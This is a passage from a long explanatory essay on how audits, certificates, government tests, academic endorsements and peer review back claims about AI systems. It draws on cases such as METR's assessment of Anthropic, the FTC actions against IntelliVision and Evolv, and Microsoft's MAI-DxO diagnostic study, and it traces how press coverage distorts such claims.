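Such reports would be easier to interpret if evaluators used a common scale for how much they had checked and how much they had taken on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose one with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The higher levels also cover more of the organisation.

AAL-1 was the highest level reached in practice in January 2026, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for the most capable AI systems. At this level, the auditor mainly studies a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company. The auditor could say, "This system met the stated criteria in our tests, assuming that what the company told us is true."

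AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the most advanced AI companies. At this level, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on what the company says, and examines risks across the company. That might support a statement such as "We examined internal records, interviewed staff and found that the company's safety practices match its published policy, except in the following respects."

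At AAL-3, the auditor would make still fewer assumptions and examine more of the company's systems and processes. It could attest that it had checked the important claims against evidence the company had not simply handed over. It could not rule out an elaborate deception, since the paper reserves that assurance for the top level.

An AAL-4 auditor could say, "We have ruled out the possibility that the company deceived us about anything material." To say this about compute, for example, the auditor would have to know that the records for the known data centres were accurate and that no undisclosed ones existed. Brundage and colleagues say that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and call for research and pilots to change that.

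METR's assessment of Anthropic doesn't fit neatly on the scale. The access to internal data and staff resembles AAL-2, but METR investigated one question, while an AAL-2 audit would cover the company's risks much more broadly. Readers would learn less from a single label than from METR's own description of what it saw.

Cotra's essay also raises a more basic objection to auditing at this stage. An auditor needs a definite claim to check, and Cotra thinks companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring that risk either. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had fully followed its policy without anyone knowing whether the policy worked. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence, as METR did at Anthropic, and leave formal verification until there are good enough standards.

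Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to evaluate practices and choose their own metrics, so the two positions overlap a good deal and differ mostly on what should come first. Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR, and might benefit if auditing became routine, but they also know better than most how little an evaluator can currently check.

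The paper also proposes that audit conclusions expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, which in AI can happen within weeks. METR put "October 2026" in the title of its assessment, and citations of the estimate should include that date.

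## What certificates and government test results confirm

METR designed its assessment of Anthropic around one question, so it is hard to compare with assessments of other developers. A certifier checks every client against the same published requirements, which makes certificates easy to compare and look up. However, those requirements may have little to do with the ability a company is advertising.

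### The chain behind a certificate

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system "meets specific requirements". The requirements come from a standard, and a *certification body* checks whether its client meets them. An *accreditation body* checks the certification body and formally recognises that it follows the international rules for certifiers.

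For example, Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, holds a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. It names the chain of organisations involved in certifying it.

| Organisation | What it does | What it vouches for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | Publish the standard | Nothing about AWS |
| Schellman Compliance | Certifies AWS | AWS's system for managing AI meets the standard, for the services listed on the certificate |
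| ANAB, a US accreditation body | Accredits Schellman | Schellman is competent to certify |

Global ACI, an international organisation, coordinates the accreditation bodies so that a certificate from one country is recognised in others. It has had this role since 1 January 2026, according to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) page *Global ACI*.

Certifiers don't have to be accredited, and ISO says that those without accreditation may still be reputable. But an unaccredited certificate gives the reader no outside evidence that the certifier was competent.

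ISO does not certify companies, and it does not let them use its logo to advertise a certificate. They should use their certifier's logo instead. ISO recommends the wording "certified to ISO 9001:2015" for its quality-management standard, and the equivalent for AI would be "certified to ISO/IEC 42001:2023". The common phrase "ISO certified" wrongly suggests that ISO issued the certificate, and it omits which standard the certifier used. A certified company also shouldn't call itself "accredited", because that term applies to its certifier.

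### Products, people and management systems

A product certificate confirms that a product meets stated requirements, such as a limit on how hot a charger may get. A certificate for a person usually confirms that they have passed an exam or shown enough experience. A management-system certificate covers how an organisation runs part of its work, including who is responsible for it and what happens when something goes wrong.

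Certifiers try to stop clients from passing off a management-system certificate as a product certificate. Bureau Veritas, a large certification company, suggests that clients describe a product as made under a "management system certified by Bureau Veritas against ISO 9001:2015". This wording makes clear that the certifier checked the system and not the product.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems. ISO/IEC (2025) define such a system as the connected parts of an organisation that set policies and objectives for AI, along with the processes for achieving them. To get a certificate, a company must show, among other things, that it assesses the risks of its AI systems, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds.

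ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum accuracy, though an auditor may well look at test results. A company whose chatbot gave wrong answers to 30 per cent of customers' questions could still get a certificate if it measured the errors, had decided what to do about them and kept records of doing it. A start-up with a far better chatbot would fail if it had none of these processes. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* refers auditors to other standards, including ISO/IEC 4213, for measuring performance.

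A certifier can use the certificate as one input when certifying an AI product under a separate scheme, but the product must also meet that scheme's requirements.

### Rules for the AI auditors

Certifiers had no international rules specific to AI management systems until July 2025, when ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. According to ISO (2025), auditors need specialised knowledge to judge how a company handles matters such as data quality and transparency.

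The new standard covers auditors' technical competence, conflicts of interest and how to define the scope of a certificate. It has a mandatory annex on how much time an audit should take, which limits how far certifiers can compete by offering quicker audits. Accreditation bodies can also use it to assess certifiers. But readers of a certificate issued before July 2025 can't assume the auditor followed these rules.

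### What companies say about their certificates

AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* says an independent third party has validated that the company is "taking proactive steps to manage risks and opportunities associated with AI development". That is a fair description of a management system, and it makes no claim about how well any model performs. But it refers to AWS as a whole, while the certificate covers only the services listed on it. AWS explains this on another page, where it also warns customers that they are "not automatically certified by association".

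Genesys, which sells customer-service software, is less careful. Its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* describes certification as demonstrating that the company applies the standard's controls "to ensure responsible development and use of AI systems". This is accurate as a description of what the controls are for, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that the certifier found the company's AI systems responsible, which is a much larger claim.

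Certifiers can exaggerate as well. SGS, one of the largest, tells prospective clients that its certificate will confirm that their system is "robust, compliant and future-ready". An audit can establish compliance, but "robust" is vague, and no auditor can confirm today that a system is ready for future developments in AI.

### The case for certificates

Certification follows published rules, unlike the olympiad's marking of AI entries in 2025. Anyone can buy ISO/IEC 42001 and read the requirements. A second certifier could audit the same company against the standard and should reach the same decision, but auditors sample records and use judgement, so they won't always agree.

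Accredited certificates are also easy to check. ISO directs readers to CertSearch, a database that shows whether a certificate is valid and whether the certifier is accredited. Someone who doubts a company's press release can therefore check the certificate without asking the company.

Certificates can also be withdrawn, which is perhaps their greatest advantage over a one-off evaluation. Linford & Company's *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services* describes the usual three-year cycle, with surveillance audits every year and a new certification audit at the end. ISO/IEC 42006 has rules for suspending or withdrawing a certificate, or reducing its scope. METR can publish a correction, but it has no routine duty to recheck its conclusions each year.

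The client pays the certifier, though, and the detailed audit report normally stays private. The public learns that a company passed and what the certificate covers, but not whether it passed easily. Audits are a year apart, which is a long time in AI, but a company's procedures change much more slowly than its models.

### IntelliVision and the NIST results

Government test results usually contain the numbers that a certificate leaves out, and they can contradict a company's advertising. IntelliVision sold face recognition software that its parent company built into home security products. From late 2018 to early 2024, IntelliVision claimed "zero gender or racial bias" on its website, and it told trade customers that the software's accuracy was among the highest on the market.

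The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, challenged these claims in December 2024. Its complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, relied partly on public test results from NIST, the US standards institute. NIST found that the error rates of the algorithms IntelliVision submitted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 differed by sex and region of birth. As of 19 December 2023, none of the company's algorithms was among the 100 best on one measure, how often the software fails to recognise that two pictures show the same person.

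A low rank contradicts a claim to have one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, but it does not necessarily mean the software is bad, because the error rates of good algorithms can be very close together.

The FTC did not accuse IntelliVision of misquoting NIST. But a company in its position could have truthfully advertised that NIST had tested its algorithms, and many customers would have assumed that the algorithms did well. NIST tries to prevent that assumption. Its *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), which covers searches for one face among many, requires companies that use their results to add that the results "do not constitute an endorsement of any particular system, product, service, or company".

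The agreement also bars anonymous entries, and a company can't withdraw once NIST has received its software. NIST publishes all the results, so companies can't hide bad ones. However, the software doesn't have to be for sale, so a NIST score may belong to a version that no customer has, as happened with Llama 4's rating on LMArena.

This kind of test could not verify some of IntelliVision's claims. The company said it had trained its software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the company had used pictures of about 100,000 people and then generated variants of those pictures. NIST receives a finished program and counts its mistakes, and that count doesn't show how many people were in the training data.

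Other claims were too absolute for any test to support. IntelliVision said its "anti-spoofing" technology ensured that nobody could fool the system with a photo or video. If a laboratory tried 1,000 photos and none worked, it could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that such photos succeed less than about 0.3 per cent of the time. That would be an impressive result, but it wouldn't show that the system can't be fooled.

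The "zero bias" claim had a different problem. IntelliVision never said what it meant by bias, so in attestation terms it had announced a result without giving the criteria. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, stressed that the FTC was not adopting a definition. He wrote that equal error rates across groups are one possible meaning, but that others might judge bias by the developers' intentions or by how carefully they trained the system. Since IntelliVision had left customers to choose a meaning, it had to be able to support every reasonable interpretation.

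IntelliVision settled with the FTC, so no court ruled on the allegations. The final order, which the FTC approved 5–0 in January 2025, bars the company from making claims about accuracy or lack of bias unless it has "competent and reliable testing" to support them.

### Evolv and the British test

IntelliVision's advertising was inconsistent with public test results. The dispute over Evolv, a US company that makes AI weapons scanners for stadiums and schools, was about who had done the testing and what the testers had concluded.

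In a press release of 20 February 2024, Evolv listed the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) among the testers that had found its scanner "highly effective at detecting firearms and many other types of weapons". BBC News then reported that the NPSA does not do this type of testing. Evolv changed the release and said that an independent company had "tested and validated" the scanner using NPSA standards.

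That company, Metrix NDT, also disputed the new version. Its managing director, Nick Fox, told BBC News that the company had tested the scanner against NPSA specifications, but it was "not correct to say we 'validated' the system". When asked whether Metrix had found the scanner highly effective, he replied that it was not the firm's job "to pass any value judgements on the results".

Fox's answer makes sense given how the test works. NPSA's *Discriminative Metal Detection Systems Test Method* describes a standard way to measure how well a scanner tells weapons from harmless objects such as keys. It sets no threshold for acceptable performance, so buyers must judge whether the results are good enough for their site. Unlike the clearance of a medical device, which ends in a regulator's decision, this test produces only measurements, so a scanner could complete it even if it missed half the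 weapons.

The amended release from Evolv (2024) now states that Evolv commissioned Metrix. But it still uses the words "tested and validated" and introduces its list with the claim that all the third-party tests found the scanner highly effective.

Evolv corrected a second item on the same list. It had presented a designation under the SAFETY Act, a US law that encourages anti-terrorism technology, as an example of third-party testing. According to BBC News, the Department of Homeland Security evaluates existing evidence for this designation and does not run a new test. Evolv changed the heading to include "expert evaluation". Its website has described the designation inconsistently since then. Evolv's *Third-Party Testing* describes it as "validating its reliability at detecting concealed weapons", but when Evolv announced the same designation for its bag scanner, it explained that the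 designation may bring some protection from legal liability.

Two of Evolv's competitors describe their own NPSA tests much more exactly. Xtract One and Thruvision (2026) both report that the NPSA is confident that they followed its method and that the results are "an accurate reflection of system performance". Both add that the test is not pass/fail and that the NPSA does not endorse or approve products tested this way, which leaves the buyer to judge the results. The companies also say that their scanners have shown "capability" for screening people for weapons, which means little without the detection rates.

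Xtract One's scanner also appears in the NPSA's catalogue of security equipment. That could mislead people, because the catalogue also lists products the NPSA has approved, meaning those that have achieved a performance rating against its standards. A buyer has to read the entry to find out whether a product is approved.

### How independent was the independent test?

The FTC's own case against Evolv, settled in November 2024, partly concerned a different test. NCS4, a sports-security centre at the University of Southern Mississippi, had tested the scanner at an Ohio stadium in 2021. Evolv promoted the resulting report as validation by a "trusted, fully independent third party". According to Ferguson's summary of the complaint, Evolv did not disclose that it had helped design the experiment, had worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report and had sponsored lunches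 at the centre's conferences.

The report had two versions. NBC 5 Chicago found that the 25-page version Evolv released made the scanner look fairly good. A 52-page version, which became public by mistake, showed that the scanner had detected most guns but only 58 per cent of knives.

Evolv has said it did not change the centre's results and offered serious customers the complete report. This may be true even if the FTC's account is right, since leaving out a bad result does not change the others. METR warned its readers about Anthropic's redactions, but anyone who saw only the 25-page report had no such warning.

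The settlement bars Evolv from misrepresenting tests or their results. Evolv disagreed with the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024). The company also pointed out that the FTC had not challenged the basic effectiveness of its technology. A scanner can be good at finding guns even if its maker has described the tests inaccurately.

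Evolv has since become more open about its sources. It now labels the Metrix test as commissioned and lists other tests, including a 2025 test by a Department of Homeland Security laboratory. Authorised organisations can request that report directly from the laboratory instead of relying on Evolv's copy, but the general public still can't read it.

### What the FTC expects of expert endorsers

The FTC's EndorsementGuides, revised in 2023, give general guidance on using outside endorsements in advertising. They explain how the FTC interprets the law against deceptive advertising. They are not binding rules, so the FTC still has to show that a particular advertisement was deceptive.

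Under the Guides, an expert who endorses a product must have expertise relevant to the claim and must have used that expertise to examine the product. The examination must be at least as thorough as other experts in the field would normally need to support the same conclusion. If an advertisement implies that the expert compared the product with its competitors, the expert must have done so.

An organisation's endorsement must also come from a process that fairly reflects its collective judgement, because consumers tend to think an organisation's view is more reliable than one person's. The Guides give the example of a mattress endorsed by a chiropractic association. The association must have had recognised experts evaluate the mattress, or have used a standard it had already adopted for mattresses in general, not one designed around the special features of the advertised mattress.

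Google's dispute with the olympiad grader was about much the same question. The Guides would not settle whether the process behind the olympiad president's statement was sufficient.

Since October 2024, a separate FTC rule has prohibited a company from presenting an organisation it controls as a source of independent reviews of products like its own. Companies that break the rule can face civil penalties. Evolv did not control the Mississippi centre, so a case like Evolv's would still depend on the general law.

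The requirement for relevant expertise could matter a great deal for AI, because companies sell the same model for many purposes. A mathematician who has graded a model's proofs is well placed to endorse its mathematics. If the company used that endorsement to advertise the model's medical advice, the mathematician's expertise would be in the wrong field.

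## What academic partners and peer reviewers confirm

How useful a scholar's endorsement is depends on both their expertise in the relevant field and what they did. A mathematician who set the problem knows different things from one who marked the answer or gave a reporter a quote.

| Role | What the scholar knows firsthand | What the scholar usually takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying a problem | What the company received, and whether the scholar had published the answer | How the system reached its answer |
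| Judging an output | Whether it is correct, and often whether it is new | Who or what produced it, and in how many attempts |
| Running a laboratory test | Whether the prediction held in that laboratory | How many other predictions the system made |
| Co-authoring | The scholar's own part of the work | The company's part |
| Reviewing for a journal | Whether the written argument holds together | Raw data, logs and undisclosed attempts |
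| Being quoted | Whether such a result would matter to the field | Nearly everything about this particular result |

Scientific American described an AI system that worked with Ginkgo, a biotechnology company, to make a protein more cheaply. After two months and more than 36,000 different reaction mixtures, the cost was about 40 per cent below a benchmark from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. Ginkgo ran the experiments, so its staff knew how much protein they produced. Jewett called the result "a pretty big deal". He is an excellent judge of the result's importance because the benchmark was his, but his remark doesn't confirm the measurements.

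### Google's co-scientist and the phage tails

Google's AI co-scientist is a set of language models that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London tested it with a question that the group had already answered in unpublished work.

The question concerned cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that travel between bacteria inside protein shells. They make their own shells, but to get into a new cell they need tails from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage's tail usually fits only a narrow range of bacteria, so it was puzzling that cf-PICIs turned up in so many species. The group had found by experiment that cf-PICIs take tails from many different phages. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (2025) reports that the co-scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was the same.

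Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer. He knew his group hadn't published the result, which it was withholding because of a pending patent, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025). But only Google could tell him what other data its system had access to.

Horizons reports that the group gave the system a research question, an introduction and a list of references, all by Penadés's colleague da Costa. Google's paper in Nature, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describes the input as "only minimal background information". The input was short, but people who know the answer to a question tend to write an introduction that points towards it, even if they try not to.

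The group's 2023 paper on how cf-PICIs take phage tails mattered more, and the system had access to it. At the time, the researchers thought cf-PICIs could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that the elements could also pick up tails floating outside it. Critics argued that the system had everything it needed to find the answer, and that it may have succeeded because it missed the apparent limitation that had stopped the researchers.

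That last step had still taken specialists years, and the AI took two days. One correct hypothesis can't show whether the system reasoned its way past a wrong assumption or never noticed it. The difference hardly matters to a laboratory short of ideas, but it affects how well anyone can predict the system's performance on the next question. Rerunning the test without the 2023 paper would help, as would trying a few dozen more questions with unpublished answers. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, called Google's study "more of a showcase paper".

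Penadés's group could confirm that the hypothesis matched its finding. It could also assess the other four of the system's top five hypotheses, and it reported that some of the five had opened new lines of research in its laboratories. Few people outside the field could have judged that. But the group was not entirely separate from Google. Google's listing of the paper still includes what looks like an internal note that an earlier approval covered only an enquiry to a journal, so the company probably had some say over when the paper came out.

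The order of events also affects what the match shows. The experiments came before the system generated its hypothesis, so the group already knew that its question had an interesting answer. A laboratory that follows up an AI's idea on an unanswered question risks finding nothing. *A Process-Centric Survey of AI for Scientific Discovery Through the EXHYTE Framework* says the system's hypothesis "was experimentally validated", which suggests that the experiments came afterwards.

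Gary Peltz of Stanford used Google's AI co-scientist to look for treatments for liver fibrosis (scarring). His team gave the system a single prompt and tested its suggestions on lab-grown liver tissue. In PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, Peltz says that he prepared the prompt carefully and that it named the research area and the experimental method. The team published the prompt and the response, so readers can judge how much of the idea was already in the prompt.

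### What "open" meant on the Erdős site

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president of science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on eleven others. The evidence that the problems were unsolved was that a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom listed them as "open".

Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. Bloom's site had listed them as "open", which meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

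Bloom began collecting the problems in 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones mathematicians had solved and which they had forgotten, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). He had never said that nobody had solved them. The label accurately recorded what one expert knew, but Weil treated it as a finding about all of mathematics.

The search itself was a real achievement. The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney had noticed that problem 339 looked too easy to have stayed open for so long. In the past he would have searched Google for a reference, but this time he used ChatGPT, which found one. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used it to find lost solutions to nine more problems. It would have been true, and still impressive, to say that GPT-5 found ten solutions that the site's maintainer had missed.

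An auditor could easily have passed Weil's claim, though people who distrust academic endorsements often want formal audits instead. An auditor who checked the problem numbers against the site would have found all ten listed as open. One who read the transcripts would have seen GPT-5 citing old papers, but would have needed a fair amount of mathematics to tell whether those papers settled the problems or only came close. Bloom had no access to OpenAI's records and didn't need it. A partner who knows the subject can notice that a question is too easy, a comparison is unfair or somebody published the answer years ago, and an auditor's checklist may include none of these.

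AI systems have since solved open Erdős problems outright. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced mathematical training, got a solution from a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro. Leading mathematicians had tried the problem and failed, which is much better evidence that it was unsolved than an "open" label on a website. The article cautions that many earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems had turned out to be less original than they looked.

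Bloom now has a more formal part in testing such claims. He chose the 68 problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) from the 652 still open on his site in August 2026, based on interest and difficulty. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, working alone on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has since replaced, scored 3 per cent. That is a low score on problems chosen partly for difficulty, but it means that an AI resolved two research problems without help. If somebody later found an older solution to one of them, the AI's proof would still be valid, though it would no longer be the first.

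### The AI Scientist's workshop paper

Bloom knew that he was looking at GPT-5's work, but reviewers at a 2025 workshop judged a paper without knowing that an AI had written it. The workshop was part of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper came from the AI Scientist-v2, a system built by the company Sakana AI with researchers at the University of British Columbia and Oxford.

The conference's leadership and the workshop's organisers agreed to the experiment in advance. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the company gave the system a broad topic, and the system did everything else, including the hypothesis, the code and the references. The team then read the system's papers and submitted the three it thought best. The organisers told reviewers that three of the workshop's 43 papers might be AI-generated,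 but not which ones.

One of the three papers got scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The other two scored below it. Sakana AI then withdrew the successful paper, as everyone had agreed beforehand, so the organisers never carried out the meta-review, in which they could still have rejected it. The company disclosed this and explained that by "passing peer review" it meant an average score above the threshold.

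The reviewers' scores are good evidence that the paper met the workshop's standard, particularly as the reviewers couldn't favour or punish it for being AI-generated. But they are weaker evidence of the quality of the system's usual output, because the team submitted three papers. If each paper independently had a 30 per cent chance of doing well enough, at least one would succeed about 66 per cent of the time. The team had also picked the three from a larger batch, and Sakana AI doesn't say how large.

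The workshop's standard was also modest. Sakana AI puts acceptance rates at 60 to 70 per cent for workshops like this one and 20 to 30 per cent for the main conferences. Its own researchers reviewed all three papers and judged none good enough for the main conference. They also found embarrassing citation errors, including one that credited a well-known type of neural network from 1997 to a 2016 source. The company published these reviews with the papers.

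Nature published the research on the AI Scientist in March 2026. In its announcement, *The AI Scientist* (2026), the Vector Institute, a Canadian research institute where one of the co-authors is a faculty member, calls the workshop result the first time a fully AI-authored paper had cleared "formal academic scrutiny". But Nature's reviewers assessed a paper written by people about the system. Their approval doesn't show that the workshop paper meets Nature's standard, and it doesn't replace the meta-review that the workshop paper never had.

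### What peer reviewers take on trust

Journal reviewers normally ask whether the work is new, whether the method could answer the question, whether the statistics are sound and whether the conclusions follow. They work from the manuscript and its supplements, and sometimes the code. They rarely repeat the experiments, and they usually have to assume that the data are genuine and the authors accurately described what they did.

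Reviewers can be very tough within those limits. One Nature reviewer wrote that a medical AI agent's claims of "fully autonomous" operation and superiority over doctors were "not yet supported by the evidence presented", and complained that the evaluation was opaque. For some papers, the journal publishes a file of the reviewers' reports and the authors' replies. The file for *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Brenner, 2026) includes every report on each version, apart from any redactions to protect patients, unpublished data or third-party material. Readers can check such a file to see whether anyone asked about the number of runs, which they can't learn from the label "peer-reviewed" alone.

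Undisclosed attempts are the hardest problem for a reviewer. If a team tests 20 versions of a system that has no real advantage, the chance that at least one will pass the usual 5 per cent test of statistical significance is about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the team writes up only that version, the paper can look flawless. To detect this, the reviewer would need a log of all 20 tests or a plan filed in advance, as drug trials require.

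Journals put some of the responsibility on authors instead. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, expects every author to have contributed substantially, approved the final version and agreed to be accountable for the work. It also advises researchers against agreements that let a sponsor restrict their access to the study's data. When a sponsor has a financial interest in the outcome, editors may ask authors to sign a statement that they had full access to the data.

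The journal Science requires the senior author from each group to have examined the raw data their own group produced. In a paper by a company and a university, the university's senior author can meet that rule without opening the company's logs. A university's name on the author list is therefore weaker evidence about the AI runs than a statement that the university's researchers had the complete logs and analysed them. Even a co-author who has seen everything can't independently confirm the claim, because it is also their own.

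### Microsoft's simulated patients

Microsoft's MAI-DxO study, which Science published on 22 October 2026, shows what reviewers can and can't examine. MAI-DxO is a scaffold that makes language models act as a panel of doctors, who suggest diagnoses, choose tests and debate the results. Microsoft's earlier preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describes the test, which turns 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step exercises. The AI or doctor starts with a short summary and has to ask for everything else. Another model, the "gatekeeper", has the case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request.

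In the 2025 version of Microsoft's MAI-DxO study, 21 doctors worked without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. That comparison was unfair to the doctors, who look things up at work. 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that the study in Science also has results for doctors who could use textbooks and the internet.

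| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, 2025 version | 85% | 20% without references |
| Journal cases, in Science | 83% | 22% without references, 36% with them |
| Emergency admissions, in Science | 80% | 47% |

Reviewers often ask for fairer comparisons, such as this one with doctors who could use references, though Microsoft may have added it unprompted. The AI was more than four times as accurate as the doctors in the 2025 version, but 2.3 times as accurate as doctors who could use references in the later one. News reports used both comparisons in Science. 박 led with "3.7 times", while Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, chose "more than twice". Both are correct, but the lower figure better reflects how doctors work.

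The reviewers could assess the choice of cases, the rules for the doctors, the scoring and the statistics. Sampling error is a minor concern, because with 304 cases the 95 per cent confidence interval around 83 per cent runs from about 79 to 87. But the reviewers couldn't know how many designs Microsoft's team had tried on these cases before choosing the final one, unless Microsoft gave them its development records. Microsoft plans to give researchers the evaluation code and the method for estimating costs, so others can test their own systems in the same way.

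The results are strong evidence that MAI-DxO beats generalists at working through difficult written cases. The emergency cases matter because the journal's cases are unusually hard, and a system could be good at rare diseases but poor at recognising common ones. However, the study didn't compare the AI with the specialists or teams who, as TechCrunch pointed out, would normally handle the hardest cases. The simulation also didn't establish what would happen to patients, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The reviewers presumably had no say over the title of Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

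Science had published a different kind of study in April, in which researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI model, partly on real patients from the hospital's emergency department. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that they graded its diagnoses at three points between triage and admission, and that it matched and often outperformed doctors. The hospital had already treated these patients, so this study didn't show whether the AI would have improved their care either. But the researchers vouching for the result had run the model themselves and knew what they had asked it and how often. Microsoft has now started a study of MAI-DxO with the same hospital, on current patients.

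## How the statements change when they are cited

Peer reviewers have no say over a company's press release, and a contest's president has none over the headlines. As other people repeat an attestor's statement, they tend to change it in one of these ways:

- They drop a limit, such as the kind of task tested.
- They present the company's paraphrase as the attestor's own words.
- They turn a score into a medal.
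- They turn success at one task into a general ability.
- They let the part that the attestor checked stand for the whole claim.

### From a gold-medal score to a gold medal

In Google's 21 July 2025 announcement of its olympiad result, Dolinar called 35 points "a gold medal score". Luong and Lockhart used "gold-medal standard" in the title and "gold-medal level performance" in the text. All three phrases compare the score with a threshold. They do not mean that anyone awarded Google a medal, and under the olympiad's regulations only students on national teams compete for one.

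Three of the four headlines were looser, reporting a gold medal win instead of a gold-level performance. VentureBeat announced a "gold medal win", iPhone in Canada ran *Google Gemini Deep Think Wins Gold at IMO 2025* (2025), and Ars Technica ran *Gemini Deep Think learns math, wins gold medal at International Math Olympiad*. TechRepublic's headline was *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*. Four headlines are not a proper sample, but the articles under the three looser ones were worded more carefully. VentureBeat's text has "gold medal-level performance", for example, and Ars Technica's has "good enough for gold medal status".

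Reporters also repeated Google's account of the grading. Ars Technica used the company's phrase "officially graded and certified" without quotation marks, so wording that one of the graders disputed reads as the reporter's own finding. iPhone in Canada credited the certification to "the official IMO grading committee", which Google's post does not mention. VentureBeat called Gemini the first AI system to receive official gold-level grading. That may be true, but Google had claimed only to be part of an "inaugural cohort".

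Two months later, Google also described the score as a win. On 17 September, Lin and Cheng wrote that the company's result at the ICPC, the university programming contest, built on Gemini's "gold-medal win" at the olympiad. Breuer (2025) called the olympiad result "our gold-medal win" in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, another Google post from the same day. Both posts describe the programming result as "gold-medal level performance", so Google was more careful in describing the new result than the older one.

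Lin and Cheng's September post ends with a note on the limits of the ICPC's review but has no such note for the IMO. A reader who starts with this post therefore won't learn from it that the IMO had not checked Google's system or processes.

Calling the score a medal hardly changes what it shows about the model's mathematical ability, but it exaggerates what the IMO did. A marker can score a proof without knowing who wrote it, whereas an organiser who awards a medal has presumably also checked who competed and under what conditions. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, avoids the problem by using the phrase "gold medal-equivalent score".

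### The caution in the last sentence

Some reports included Dolinar's caution. A story from the news agency AFP, as published by the Malaysian newspaper The Sun, ends with his warning that the organisers could not verify how much computing power was used or whether humans were involved. It also shows that his confirmation of the score reached reporters through Google.

Dawn (2025), a Pakistani newspaper, ran what appears to be the same story on 23 July. Its version includes Dolinar's remark that the solutions were "astonishing in many respects", which The Sun's version leaves out, but not the caution that The Sun's version has.

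Neither paper was necessarily trying to flatter or belittle Google. Editors who need to shorten an agency story often cut from the end, and in The Sun's version the caution comes last. Google's note on the limits of the IMO's review also comes at the end.

Both newspapers opened by reporting that humans had beaten the AI models, which exaggerates in the other direction. Five students did get full marks, but only about a tenth of the contestants won gold, so a score of 35 would have put the models ahead of most of the field.

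Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* quotes the caution at greater length, including Dolinar's point that the IMO could not validate whether the results could be reproduced. But it wrongly gives the number of students as 110, when AFP reported 641 students from 112 countries.

### METR's estimate in the Associated Press

METR attached more qualifications to its estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, so more could be lost when others cited it. Its assessment came out on 5 November 2026, and Chan and Huamani reported on it for the Associated Press (AP) the same day. ABC News ran the AP story as *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), with a one-sentence summary for search engines and social media.

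| | METR's estimate | First sentence of the AP story | ABC News summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sped up | Improvement on well-specified tasks | "developing its artificial intelligence systems" | "developing its AI systems" |
| Compared with | March 2024 to October 2025 | "a year ago" | "last year" |
| By how much | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising | "around twice" | "twice" |

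A company could develop its systems twice as quickly by releasing new models twice as often, even if each one improved no more than before. METR's estimate covered only capabilities on well-specified tasks.

The change in the period also matters, though less. A year before the story was November 2025, just after METR's comparison period ended. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to an acceleration in late 2025. If the pace had already picked up by November, a comparison with "a year ago" would give a smaller figure than METR's.

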